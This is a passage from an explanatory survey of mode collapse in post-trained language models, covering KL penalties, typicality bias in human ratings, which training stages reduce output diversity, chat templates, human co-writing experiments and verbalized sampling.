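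The calculation is correct, but the conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. An answer with a probability of 10^-43 is possible in theory but will never appear in practice.

A weak penalty also does little to prevent collapse. Going from the original four jokes to joke A alone produces a divergence of only 0.92. With a β of 0.001, the penalty subtracts less than 0.001 from the reward, so even a tiny reward advantage for joke A outweighs it. The penalty is the same if the model keeps every wording of joke A in its original proportions and drops only the other jokes. A model can therefore tell one joke in a hundred different ways and incur almost no penalty.

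Some training uses no KL penalty, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 and the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so the objection doesn't apply there. Where researchers have varied the penalty, the results are mixed. Yue and colleagues added one with a β of 0.001 and found a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128. Kirk and colleagues also saw diversity fall when they raised β. By contrast, Dierking and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model made the trained viewpoint less dominant and left the model easier to steer toward the opposing view after the same number of training steps.

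Even if a penalty kept the entropy near its starting value, the answers could still change. In the table of four jokes, a β of 0.05 leaves the entropy almost the same, even though joke D goes from the rarest to the most common. Yue and colleagues tested the link between entropy and coverage by raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

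## The view that the training data cause the narrowing

Some researchers look for the cause of mode collapse in the training data, because a training objective acts only on the examples and preferences that developers supply. If all four coffee jokes earned the same reward, for example, the exact solution of RLHF would leave them in their starting proportions, however weak the KL penalty. The cause may be raters who favor familiar answers or example answers that are too similar.

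### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling in October 2025, argue that human raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this preference typicality bias and base their argument on several findings in psychology. People come to like things through repeated exposure, think things are more likely when they recall them easily, and find text truer and better written when it is easy to process. They also examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. These findings concern human judgment in general, so Zhang and colleagues treated the bias as a hypothesis and tested it on real ratings.

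They needed a measure of familiarity. A base model learns to give typical text a high probability, so they used the logarithm of an answer's probability under the base model:

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. When α is zero, raters reward only quality. The full equation also has a noise term, which cancels out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

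The exact solution of RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). The bias contributes exp(α × log(starting probability) / β) to that multiplier, which is the starting probability raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the starting probability itself gives:

final probability = (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β) ÷ Z

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative shares. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which raises the share of the answers that were already common.

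Suppose the four coffee jokes are equally good, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The power is then 1 + 0.5/0.1, or 6. Raised to that power, joke A's probability of 0.4 becomes 0.0041 and joke B's 0.3 becomes 0.0007, while those of C and D fall almost to 0. After rescaling, the four probabilities are about 84, 15, 1 and 0 percent. The next table keeps α at 0.5 and varies β.

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
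|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Joke A | 40% | 47% | 53% | 84% | 96% |
| Joke B | 30% | 31% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Joke C | 20% | 17% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Joke D | 10% | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Joke A starts out four times as likely as joke D, and with a β of 0.1 it ends up about 4,000 times as likely. For the two to end up equally likely, joke D's true quality would have to be 0.83 higher than joke A's, compared with 0.14 higher without the bias.

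Raising probabilities to the power 6 is the same as setting the temperature to 1/6, except that it acts on whole jokes rather than tokens. The derivation assumes that the model used to measure typicality is also the one that training starts from. RLHF usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the most probable outputs of that model may differ from the base model's.

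### The test on human ratings

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then checked whether a base model assigned a higher probability to the answer rated more helpful. They averaged the log-probability over each answer's tokens so that long answers would not score lower just because of their length.

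The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. In the fitted model, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair has about a 59 percent chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

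These values can't be used directly in the formula, though they look similar to the 0.5 in the joke example, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the test used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, the power would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and joke A would rise only from 40 to 41 percent.

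The bias can still matter, because two answers can differ greatly in total probability. The reward gap is a safer basis for estimating its effect. With Llama as the base model, a one-standard-deviation advantage in typicality multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.42, a reward gap of 0.35. With a β of 0.1, training on that gap multiplies the more typical answer's odds against its rival by about 33. With a β of 1, it multiplies them by only 1.42. A modest bias among raters can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the β chosen for the training objective.

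HelpSteer let Zhang and colleagues hold correctness constant, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone. A base model may give a higher probability to the better written one, so part of their α may reflect these other kinds of quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so a test of a judge's preference for novelty has to hold quality constant.

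They also checked four more preference datasets with five base models, drawing 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is weaker. Most of these datasets have no separate ratings for correctness, so raters may have preferred the more probable answers because they were right. Zhang and colleagues take the result as evidence about human annotators, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback. Language models that act as raters may also have a typicality bias, whether or not they learned it from people.

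More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a reward model that estimates the raters' preferences perfectly can preserve their bias.

### From a bias to the main cause

Zhang and colleagues vary in how much of mode collapse they attribute to typicality bias. They call it "one pervasive cause" in one passage and the major cause in another. In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they say it plays "a central role". The ratings support the weaker wording. To show that the bias is a main cause, one would have to show that it accounts for most of the variety that models lose, and the HelpSteer test didn't measure how varied any model's answers were.

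Part of the difficulty is timing. Preferences between answers enter the recipe only at preference training, so a bias in them can't explain any narrowing that happens earlier. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, using the diversity score based on embeddings. With a direct request for one poem at a time, the figures were:

| Stage | Diversity of poems |
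|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After SFT | 20.8% |
| After DPO | 10.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost, or about 71 percent, before any preference training. DPO then removed nearly half of the remaining diversity, so preference training still mattered. The base model's score may be somewhat inflated, because base models follow instructions poorly and a poem that strays from the subject counts as different from the rest.

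Typical text could also enter supervised fine-tuning when developers choose the example answers, since they may choose conventional ones. OpenAI may have done this when it kept only top-rated outputs for text-davinci-002. But this is a conjecture, and neither the formula nor the HelpSteer test covers it.

Narrowing at the DPO stage doesn't require human raters either. Most of Olmo 3's preference pairs contrasted a large model's answer with a small model's, yet one branch of the model family lost a good deal of variety during DPO. The larger model's answers may have been more typical, or the models that judged some of the other pairs may have had a typicality bias, but no one has measured α for this data.

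*Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A model's writing can evidently narrow without a matching change in its preferences. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, whose argument is about the raters' preferences, not the trained model's. But it does mean that narrow output is poor evidence that either the model or its raters prefer typical text.

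Typicality bias probably contributes to mode collapse when human preferences guide training and the KL penalty is weak. Zhang and colleagues haven't shown that it is the main cause. Based on their figures for Tulu 3, imitation seems to cause more of the loss of diversity.

### At which stage variety disappears

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper by O'Mahony and colleagues, was one of the early attempts to measure how each step of training affects diversity. It was partly a response to the observation that ChatGPT seemed to know only a handful of jokes. The researchers trained a series of models under controlled conditions and, according to EleutherAI's page on the work, compared them with openly available models. The two kinds of training they studied affected next-token predictions and complete outputs differently, so no single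 stage caused every kind of narrowing.

Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity most. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found that diversity fell most during DPO for stories and during supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning.

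In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues proposed an explanation for the disagreement. They suspected that the stage at which a model loses variety depends on its training data, and that earlier studies had compared methods without separating them from the data. Olmo 3 suited their purpose because its data and intermediate versions are public. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model along three lines:

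- The Think models learned from the worked solutions of two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct models went through the same three stages with broader data, including answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and without the written reasoning.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no example answers and no preference pairs.

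The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For most tasks, each model answered 500 prompts 16 times. The researchers removed the Think models' written reasoning before comparing answers. The table shows the average share of the base model's variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, that remained after each stage.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
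|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

Almost all of the Think models' loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct models lost less than the Think models at that stage and much more during DPO. A researcher who tested only Think models would have blamed imitation, while one who tested only Instruct models might have blamed imitation and preference training about equally.

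The averages combine very different results from different tasks. For summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the Instruct models lost 20 percent of the base model's variety at supervised fine-tuning and another 53 percent at DPO. On GSM8K, a set of elementary math problems, DPO increased their variety, but reinforcement learning then removed 37 percent of the original amount. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the finished Think and Instruct models each kept only 22 percent.

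Variety of wording often rose as variety of meaning fell. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Some of the rise in wording variety may come from the base model's tendency to repeat sentences within a text, which would lower its score. On a few tasks, such as GSM8K, wording also became less varied.

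Some of this loss is harmless because it consists of wrong answers that the finished models no longer give. The proportion varies by task.

The 93 percent for RL-Zero is limited evidence that reinforcement learning does not cause the narrowing, because these models changed much less than the others, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 percent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for the finished Instruct model and 93 percent for Think. A model judge preferred the RL-Zero stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the Think and Instruct stories 97 percent of the time. The variety kept also differed somewhat by type of reward. Training on instructions with checkable formats kept 99 percent of the variety on average, while training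 on code that had to pass tests kept 88 percent.

### Learning from two teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' early loss of variety to their two teachers. A model trained by imitation learns the mixture of answers in its training set, so its answers can be no more varied than its teachers' combined answers. Suppose one teacher tells joke A 90 percent of the time and joke B the rest, while another tells A 80 percent of the time and joke C the rest. A student that learns equally from both will tell A 85 percent of the time, C 10 percent and B 5 percent, and will have no examples of any other joke.

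Adding one teacher that always tells joke B and another that always tells joke D would bring joke A down to about 43 percent. Adding two teachers that also prefer A would change little. The effect depends on how much the teachers disagree, and "Artificial Hivemind" by Jiang and colleagues suggests that current models often agree. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 were especially alike because their training was related.

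The best evidence for this explanation comes from the Olmo 3 recipe. Supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct models started from the Think model that had just completed the same stage, rather than from the base model. That stage had left the Think model with only 38 percent of the original variety, but more supervised fine-tuning, on answers from a wider range of sources, raised this to 62 percent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model, and janus's and Tulu's results for this stage may be due more to the examples than to the method.

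Skobelev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's variety toward that of the target population, depending on the model and the dataset. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* argues that fine-tuning usually pulls a model toward data that is much less varied than its pretraining text. The paper proposes attaching short notes about meaning to the pretraining documents, then preserving the model's range of notes during post-training. The model can then sample a note and write an answer to fit it. Models trained this way lost one-sixth as much diversity as models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

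Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied the number of sources more directly by fine-tuning models on text generated by other models. They found that text from diverse sources preserved more of the variety in the output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

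The comparison of Think and Instruct does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, format and the kinds of task they cover, and the Instruct models had an extra round of training. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model on any data. They still advise developers who value variety to avoid training on the output of only one or two models.

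Better data may also only delay the loss of variety. Instruct had much more variety than Think after supervised fine-tuning but slightly less at the end, 34 percent compared with 38 percent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but not the level it finally reaches. They think raising that level would require changing the algorithm. However, their evidence that the final level is fixed comes from two model lines in one family, and these lines shared many of the prompts used for DPO.

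### Chat templates

Post-training data has a format as well as content. Before a user's message reaches the model, software usually wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model has seen these markers around every example in its post-training.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five assistants the same requests with and without the template, using identical model weights. The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons, which covered nine tasks. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short everyday stories, its diversity score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When a model wrote 1,024 random news items with the template, nearly all were about science, but without it they also covered sports, health and politics.

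The exact markers mattered less than whether the prompt was laid out like a conversation. When Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", in tests with three of the models, answers were still narrower. A bare instruction usually gave the most variety. This fits janus's observation that text-davinci-002 collapsed most often in the formats closest to its training data.

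The template could simply be a signal that makes a model behave as an assistant. If so, removing it would also bring back some of the base model's faults. To look into this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the examples from Tulu 3's supervised stage, once with a template and once as plain text.

| | Story diversity | Elementary math (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
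| Trained and tested with the template | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Trained with the template, tested without | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Trained and tested without it | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

Dropping the template only at the time of use raised variety, but the model lost much of its skill. A model trained without a template kept most of the added variety and did at least as well as the templated model on both tests, though it did worse on a programming test. Both training runs used examples with the same content, so the format of the data can affect variety on its own. Rotating among several templates hardly helped, probably because all of them look like conversations.

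This result comes from a single small model, and Yun and colleagues did not test whether a template also narrows a base model that has never been fine-tuned. Their results also don't mean that removing the template would restore all the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues changed another aspect of format by stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, and the answers stayed about as narrow.

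### What would separate data from objective

The two views overlap more than their advocates suggest, because the narrowing depends on both the raters' bias and the training objective. In the power 1 + α/β, α comes from the raters and β from the objective. If α were zero, no choice of β would sharpen a set of equally good answers. Even with a positive α, the bias would hardly show if β were large enough.

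If the data cause the narrowing, broader examples and unbiased ratings should keep a model varied under the usual objective, whereas if the objective is the cause, the model should still become narrow. Some results count against the extreme form of each view. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for writing 1 or 2, which leaves no room for a rater's bias, and in most runs the model still ended up writing only one of the two numbers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still shared their emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity, so a better training method isn't always enough to prevent narrowing.

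An experiment that varied the data and the objective separately could show how much each contributes. Researchers would start with one base model and two sets of example answers to the same prompts, one from a single teacher and one from many teachers that disagree. They would also prepare two sets of preference pairs. One would contain ordinary ratings. For the other, they would either match the two answers in each pair for overall quality or balance the pairs so that the less typical answer was preferred half the time. Either method would bring α close to zero. They would then train the base model on every combination of example answers and preference pairs, once with a standard objective and once with an objective that raises the rewards of rarer good answers, as GX-Chen and colleagues propose.

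The most informative model to test would combine broad examples, balanced preferences and the standard objective. If it kept most of the base model's variety of meaning while improving as much as the others, the data would be the better place to intervene. If its variety fell to the level of today's assistants, better data would not be enough. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of data composition as future work, and each existing study covers only part of this design.

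## The view that much of the narrowing is wanted

Some people accept that post-training narrows a model's answers but don't consider this a fault. An assistant's job is to answer each request well, and for many requests that means giving the same good answer every time, just as it means reliably refusing some others.

### One best answer

An early commenter on janus's post illustrated this view with the question "Is X true?" A base model that gives X a probability of 80 percent will answer yes about 80 percent of the time and no otherwise. The commenter argued that an assistant should instead answer "probably" every time.

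Suppose the 80 percent is accurate, so that yes is the right answer to 80 percent of such questions. A model that answers yes 80 percent of the time and no 20 percent is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, of cases, and two people who ask it the same question get opposite answers 32 percent of the time. A model that always answers yes is right in 80 percent of cases, and one that always answers "probably" also shows people how far to trust it. This last model is a better assistant than the first, but it has collapsed under the entropy definition of mode collapse.

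The commenter also listed exceptions. A weaker model may learn to answer "yes" instead of "probably", and then asking it again won't reveal its uncertainty. Variety is also useful when a person wants to choose among several drafts, or when software takes a majority vote among several attempts at a problem. The argument is therefore strongest for questions that have a best answer, and it barely applies to requests such as a joke about coffee.

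### How much of the lost variety was error

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the Olmo 3 models' lost variety had come from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured how much the meaning varied among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones.

Suppose variety falls from 0.30 to 0.12 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.11 among correct ones. The fall among correct answers is half as large, so half of the loss is real narrowing and the other half comes from errors that the model no longer makes. Karouzos and colleagues found that the proportion depended heavily on the task:

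| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable formats (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Simple programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Most of the variety lost on the two programming tasks consisted of wrong answers, but on IFEval the models mostly lost variety among correct replies. Many different replies can keep to a word limit, for example, and the finished models gave a narrower range of them.

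The figure for HumanEval may be too low, because embeddings designed for prose can miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, using a score that rises with variety. The finished Think model scored 0.53 on HumanEval. The base and RL-Zero models scored 0.89, but on a different test, MBPP.

Real narrowing is a drawback mainly when people rely on repeated attempts. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers adds about 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to the finished Think model's, because Think's answers are nearly identical. A single answer from Think is still more accurate than the base model's most common answer.

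On HumanEval, the finished Instruct model scores lower than Think with one attempt (81.2 percent against 87.7) but higher when only one of 16 attempts has to succeed (98.2 against 95.7). On TruthfulQA, choosing the most common answer by vote made every model less accurate, because that answer was often a popular misconception.

Stories can't be split into correct and incorrect. The finished Olmo 3 models' stories varied 63 percent less in meaning than the base model's, yet a language model judge preferred the finished models' stories in over 97 percent of comparisons. If the judge's taste is a fair guide to people's, a finished model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single story. But the judge saw only two stories at a time, so a model that gave everyone the same excellent story could also win nearly every comparison. We therefore can't tell from the win rate whether the lost variety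 matters.

### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the answers are good enough to use. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described an input and let the model decide what to compute from it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if all their results matched. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

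Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, while a preference-trained model writes 24, of which 16 are different. The base model scores 0.25 and the preference-trained model scores 0.50, even though a third of the preference-trained model's valid programs are repeats.

Shypula and colleagues found much the same pattern in Llama and Tulu models with up to 70 billion parameters. When they measured variety with embeddings and ignored quality, preference-trained models were far less varied than their base models. When they counted only distinct valid programs, the preference-trained models were more varied, by an average of about 1.3 standard deviations. However, their valid programs were more repetitive than those of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

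The result may depend on sample size. A model that rarely repeats itself keeps producing new programs with more attempts, so a base model might catch up after several hundred. Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones in this way on math problems. The standard for a valid program is also low, since it only has to run.

For stories, which can't be run, another language model graded quality from 0 to 1 and judged how different two stories were. A pair's score is that difference multiplied by both quality grades. Two stories graded 0.9 that differ by 0.3 score 0.24, while two stories graded 0.5 that differ by 0.8 score 0.20. Preference training raised this score too, although it made the stories much more similar to each other.

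That reversal depends on how much weight quality gets. The formula uses both stories' grades, so halving them cuts the score to a quarter. That weighting may suit a reader who wants finished stories, but a novelist looking for a rough idea to develop might prefer the less polished, more varied pair.

### The right amount depends on the task

No single amount of variety suits every request, according to Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. They sort requests into eight types by what would make two answers usefully different. Five of their examples show the range:

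| Request | Useful difference between two answers |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct country |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method with the same result |
| Tell me a riddle. | Another theme, tone or structure |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another point of view |

Jain and colleagues tested whether people draw the same distinctions by asking 22 participants to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half the participants used the definition for the type of request, and the rest used only a general one. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the types seem to match what people already consider a meaningful difference. The study left out math problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them.

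Adding variety to every task can do harm. Jain and colleagues tested models on questions with only one right answer. When they raised the temperature or asked for diverse answers, the models gave an average of two different answers in five tries, at least one of which had to be wrong.

They also found that quality, graded with a checklist written for each prompt, barely fell when they asked GPT-4o for the kind of variety that suited each open-ended task. This weakens the case for narrowing, because narrow answers to such requests may be unnecessary even if the developer cares only about quality. Quality fell more noticeably in the open models they tested, which were also worse at recognizing the type of task.

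Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found both useful and harmful sameness by comparing models' outputs with human text of the kind that models probably learned from. For code, they used 100 easy problems from programming contests. Programs by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were correct more than twice as often as the human ones, ran faster and used less memory. But the models' correct programs were much more alike. A plagiarism detector found a great deal of overlap among the models' solutions but none among the human solutions to any problem.

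Most people who need a working program would accept that trade. But Wu and colleagues point out that companies relying on the same models may end up with the same security flaws, a risk no single user would notice.

For opinions, they collected ten human reviews of each of 742 books from the website Goodreads and had models write up to ten more. A classifier labeled each review as positive or negative. The human reviews averaged above 0.95, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), for only 2.8 percent of the books. The figure was 5.9 percent for the Llama 2 base model, 44.7 percent for Vicuna, which is Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning, and 82.1 percent for Llama 2's chat version, which went through RLHF. It was 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

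Asking Llama 2's chat version to write as a particular person lowered its figure only to 58.1 percent. A favorable review of any one book may be fair, and a reader who asks about only that book can't tell that the model praises nearly everything. The loss of variety matters more in reviews than in code, because a negative review isn't a mistake that training should remove.

### What a rater cannot see

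The case for concentration rests on judging each answer on its own, as standard RLHF does. A reward model gives joke A the same score whether the assistant tells it to one person or to ten million. But the joke loses value as it spreads, because more of the people who hear it already know it. A rater may be right every time to prefer joke A to joke B, and a model trained on those choices may still tell everyone the same joke.

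The commenter who argued for "probably" recognized that people's real preferences depend on what other copies of the model produce, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't account for. Another commenter suggested that developers show people three answers from each model when choosing β, the strength of the KL penalty. For tasks such as story ideas, people would then see the repetition and probably choose a larger β.

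### People who write with AI

Sameness across users matters less if people rework what an assistant gives them. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to AI, then rated six stories each.

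Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness, which included the chance of publication, by 9.0 percent. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The stories written with access to AI were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to up to five. The effect is modest, about a tenth of the range among stories by people who worked alone. Readers rated the individual stories as more novel even though the group had become more similar, a loss that a rater can't see when judging a single story. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from a choice that narrows the group's range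 of stories.

Their writers got only starting ideas from AI and earned nothing extra for originality. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, changed both conditions. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini as they wrote. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality.

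The assistant's full drafts were strikingly similar and shared habits such as opening a story with "I woke up". People rarely submitted these drafts unchanged, and their edits brought the texts much closer to the variety of unaided writing. Texts written with AI were still more alike on most embedding-based measures. Rewarding originality made them more varied, but not as varied as texts people wrote alone, and the improvement was statistically clear only for the camera pitches. Part of the improvement may come from competition, because only the most original entries earned the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus.

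Experience with AI didn't help. Participants who knew the tools better relied more on their suggestions and produced more similar texts.

Another experiment separated help with ideas from help with wording. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, each with a short explanation. One group worked alone. A second group received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphors and received help only with the explanations. The table shows the average similarity of a metaphor to the rest of its group, so a higher number means less variety.

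| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI helps with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI suggestions made the metaphors more alike, while AI help with the explanations had no clear effect on the metaphors. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. Dong and Yakura could no longer detect this advantage when the AI suggested metaphors, although they also couldn't show that the non-native speakers had lost more variety. When they measured each metaphor together with its explanation, both kinds of help made the texts more alike, so help with the explanations preserved the variety of people's ideas but not of their style.

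As in the 2024 study, individual writers had a reason to accept the suggestions. On average, 351 separate raters found metaphors from writers who had AI suggestions more fitting and better explained. Average ratings for novelty and surprise rose only among native speakers, and the weakest metaphors gained most.

Dong and Yakura also asked models to impersonate each of the 644 writers, using details such as age, education and first language. The most varied set of resulting metaphors, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was about three-quarters as varied as those by people who worked alone. The task was short and had a fixed format, so the gap might differ for longer writing.

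How people use an assistant also affects how varied their ideas are. *Partnering with Generative AI*, a 2025 study, found that people had more varied ideas when the assistant asked them questions than when it gave them a complete answer at once. In one of its experiments, people's ideas didn't become more alike when they went back and forth with an assistant that offered answers, either.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of this research treats AI as a helper, with a person responsible for the whole text. The loss of variety may be larger when people have AI do the writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human-written essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

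The loss could also grow over time. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) suggests a feedback loop in which narrow models make people's writing more alike and training on AI-generated text makes later models even narrower. The writing experiments each lasted a single session, so they can't test this.

We also can't tell how much of the sameness comes from post-training by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. An experiment by Padmakumar and He, which Shypula and colleagues describe, tests this more directly because both groups used AI. People who wrote essays with an RLHF-trained model produced less varied work than people who wrote with a base model.

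## Whether the lost variety can be recovered

Post-training may have made joke D an unlikely reply to the usual request while leaving the model able to tell it, in which case a different prompt should bring it back. If the model can no longer produce the joke at all, only more training can restore it. Zhang and colleagues argue that aligned models keep much of their variety and that prompting can bring it out. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods applied when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone.

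### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling changes the request and leaves the model as it is. For coffee jokes, the prompt might read:

> Write five jokes about coffee, each with the probability that you would tell it. Choose them at random from all the jokes you could tell.

The model writes all five jokes in one reply and puts a number after each, such as 0.35 or 0.08. The user can pick a favorite, or a program can draw one at random using the numbers as weights. To get thirty jokes, the user sends the prompt six times. The model generates the numbers as text, just as it does the jokes, rather than copying them from the probabilities it computes internally, so they may not match those probabilities.

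Zhang and colleagues explain the method with an extreme case, a model so collapsed that it always gives the most probable reply to a prompt. Suppose its base model told the four coffee jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The last column shows how often each joke comes up when someone draws one from the reply.

| Request | The only reply the model gives | Chance of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
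| A joke | Joke A | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Four jokes | A, B, C, D | 0.25 each |
| Four jokes with probabilities | A (0.4), B (0.3), C (0.2), D (0.1) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

The most probable reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most probable reply to a request for a list is a typical list, which has to contain several jokes. But a list doesn't show that people tell one joke four times as often as another, so a reader can do no better than draw from it evenly. If the model also gives a probability for each joke, a single reply can describe the base model's whole distribution.

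The proof shows only that such a reply could exist. It assumes that the reply covers every possible answer, and although four jokes fit easily into one reply, no reply can list every short story about a bear. It also assumes that the model gets the numbers right, and any error in them carries over to the result.

When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its answers were close to the frequencies in pretraining text. They averaged the probabilities over ten trials and compared them with how often each of the 50 states' names appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence was 0.12, compared with 0.92 for going from the original four jokes to joke A alone. When they asked for one state at a time, the model kept returning to a few, such as California and Texas.

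This close match has two possible explanations. The model may have recovered the distribution it learned in pretraining, or it may have estimated the numbers from the fact that people write about California more than Wyoming. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants varied states, but it does matter for stories and poems, where the model has no comparable facts to rely on.

### Gains in variety and their price

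Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 texts per prompt. Most of the models were from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Verbalized sampling, with five texts per reply, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity, measured with embeddings, as asking for one text at a time.

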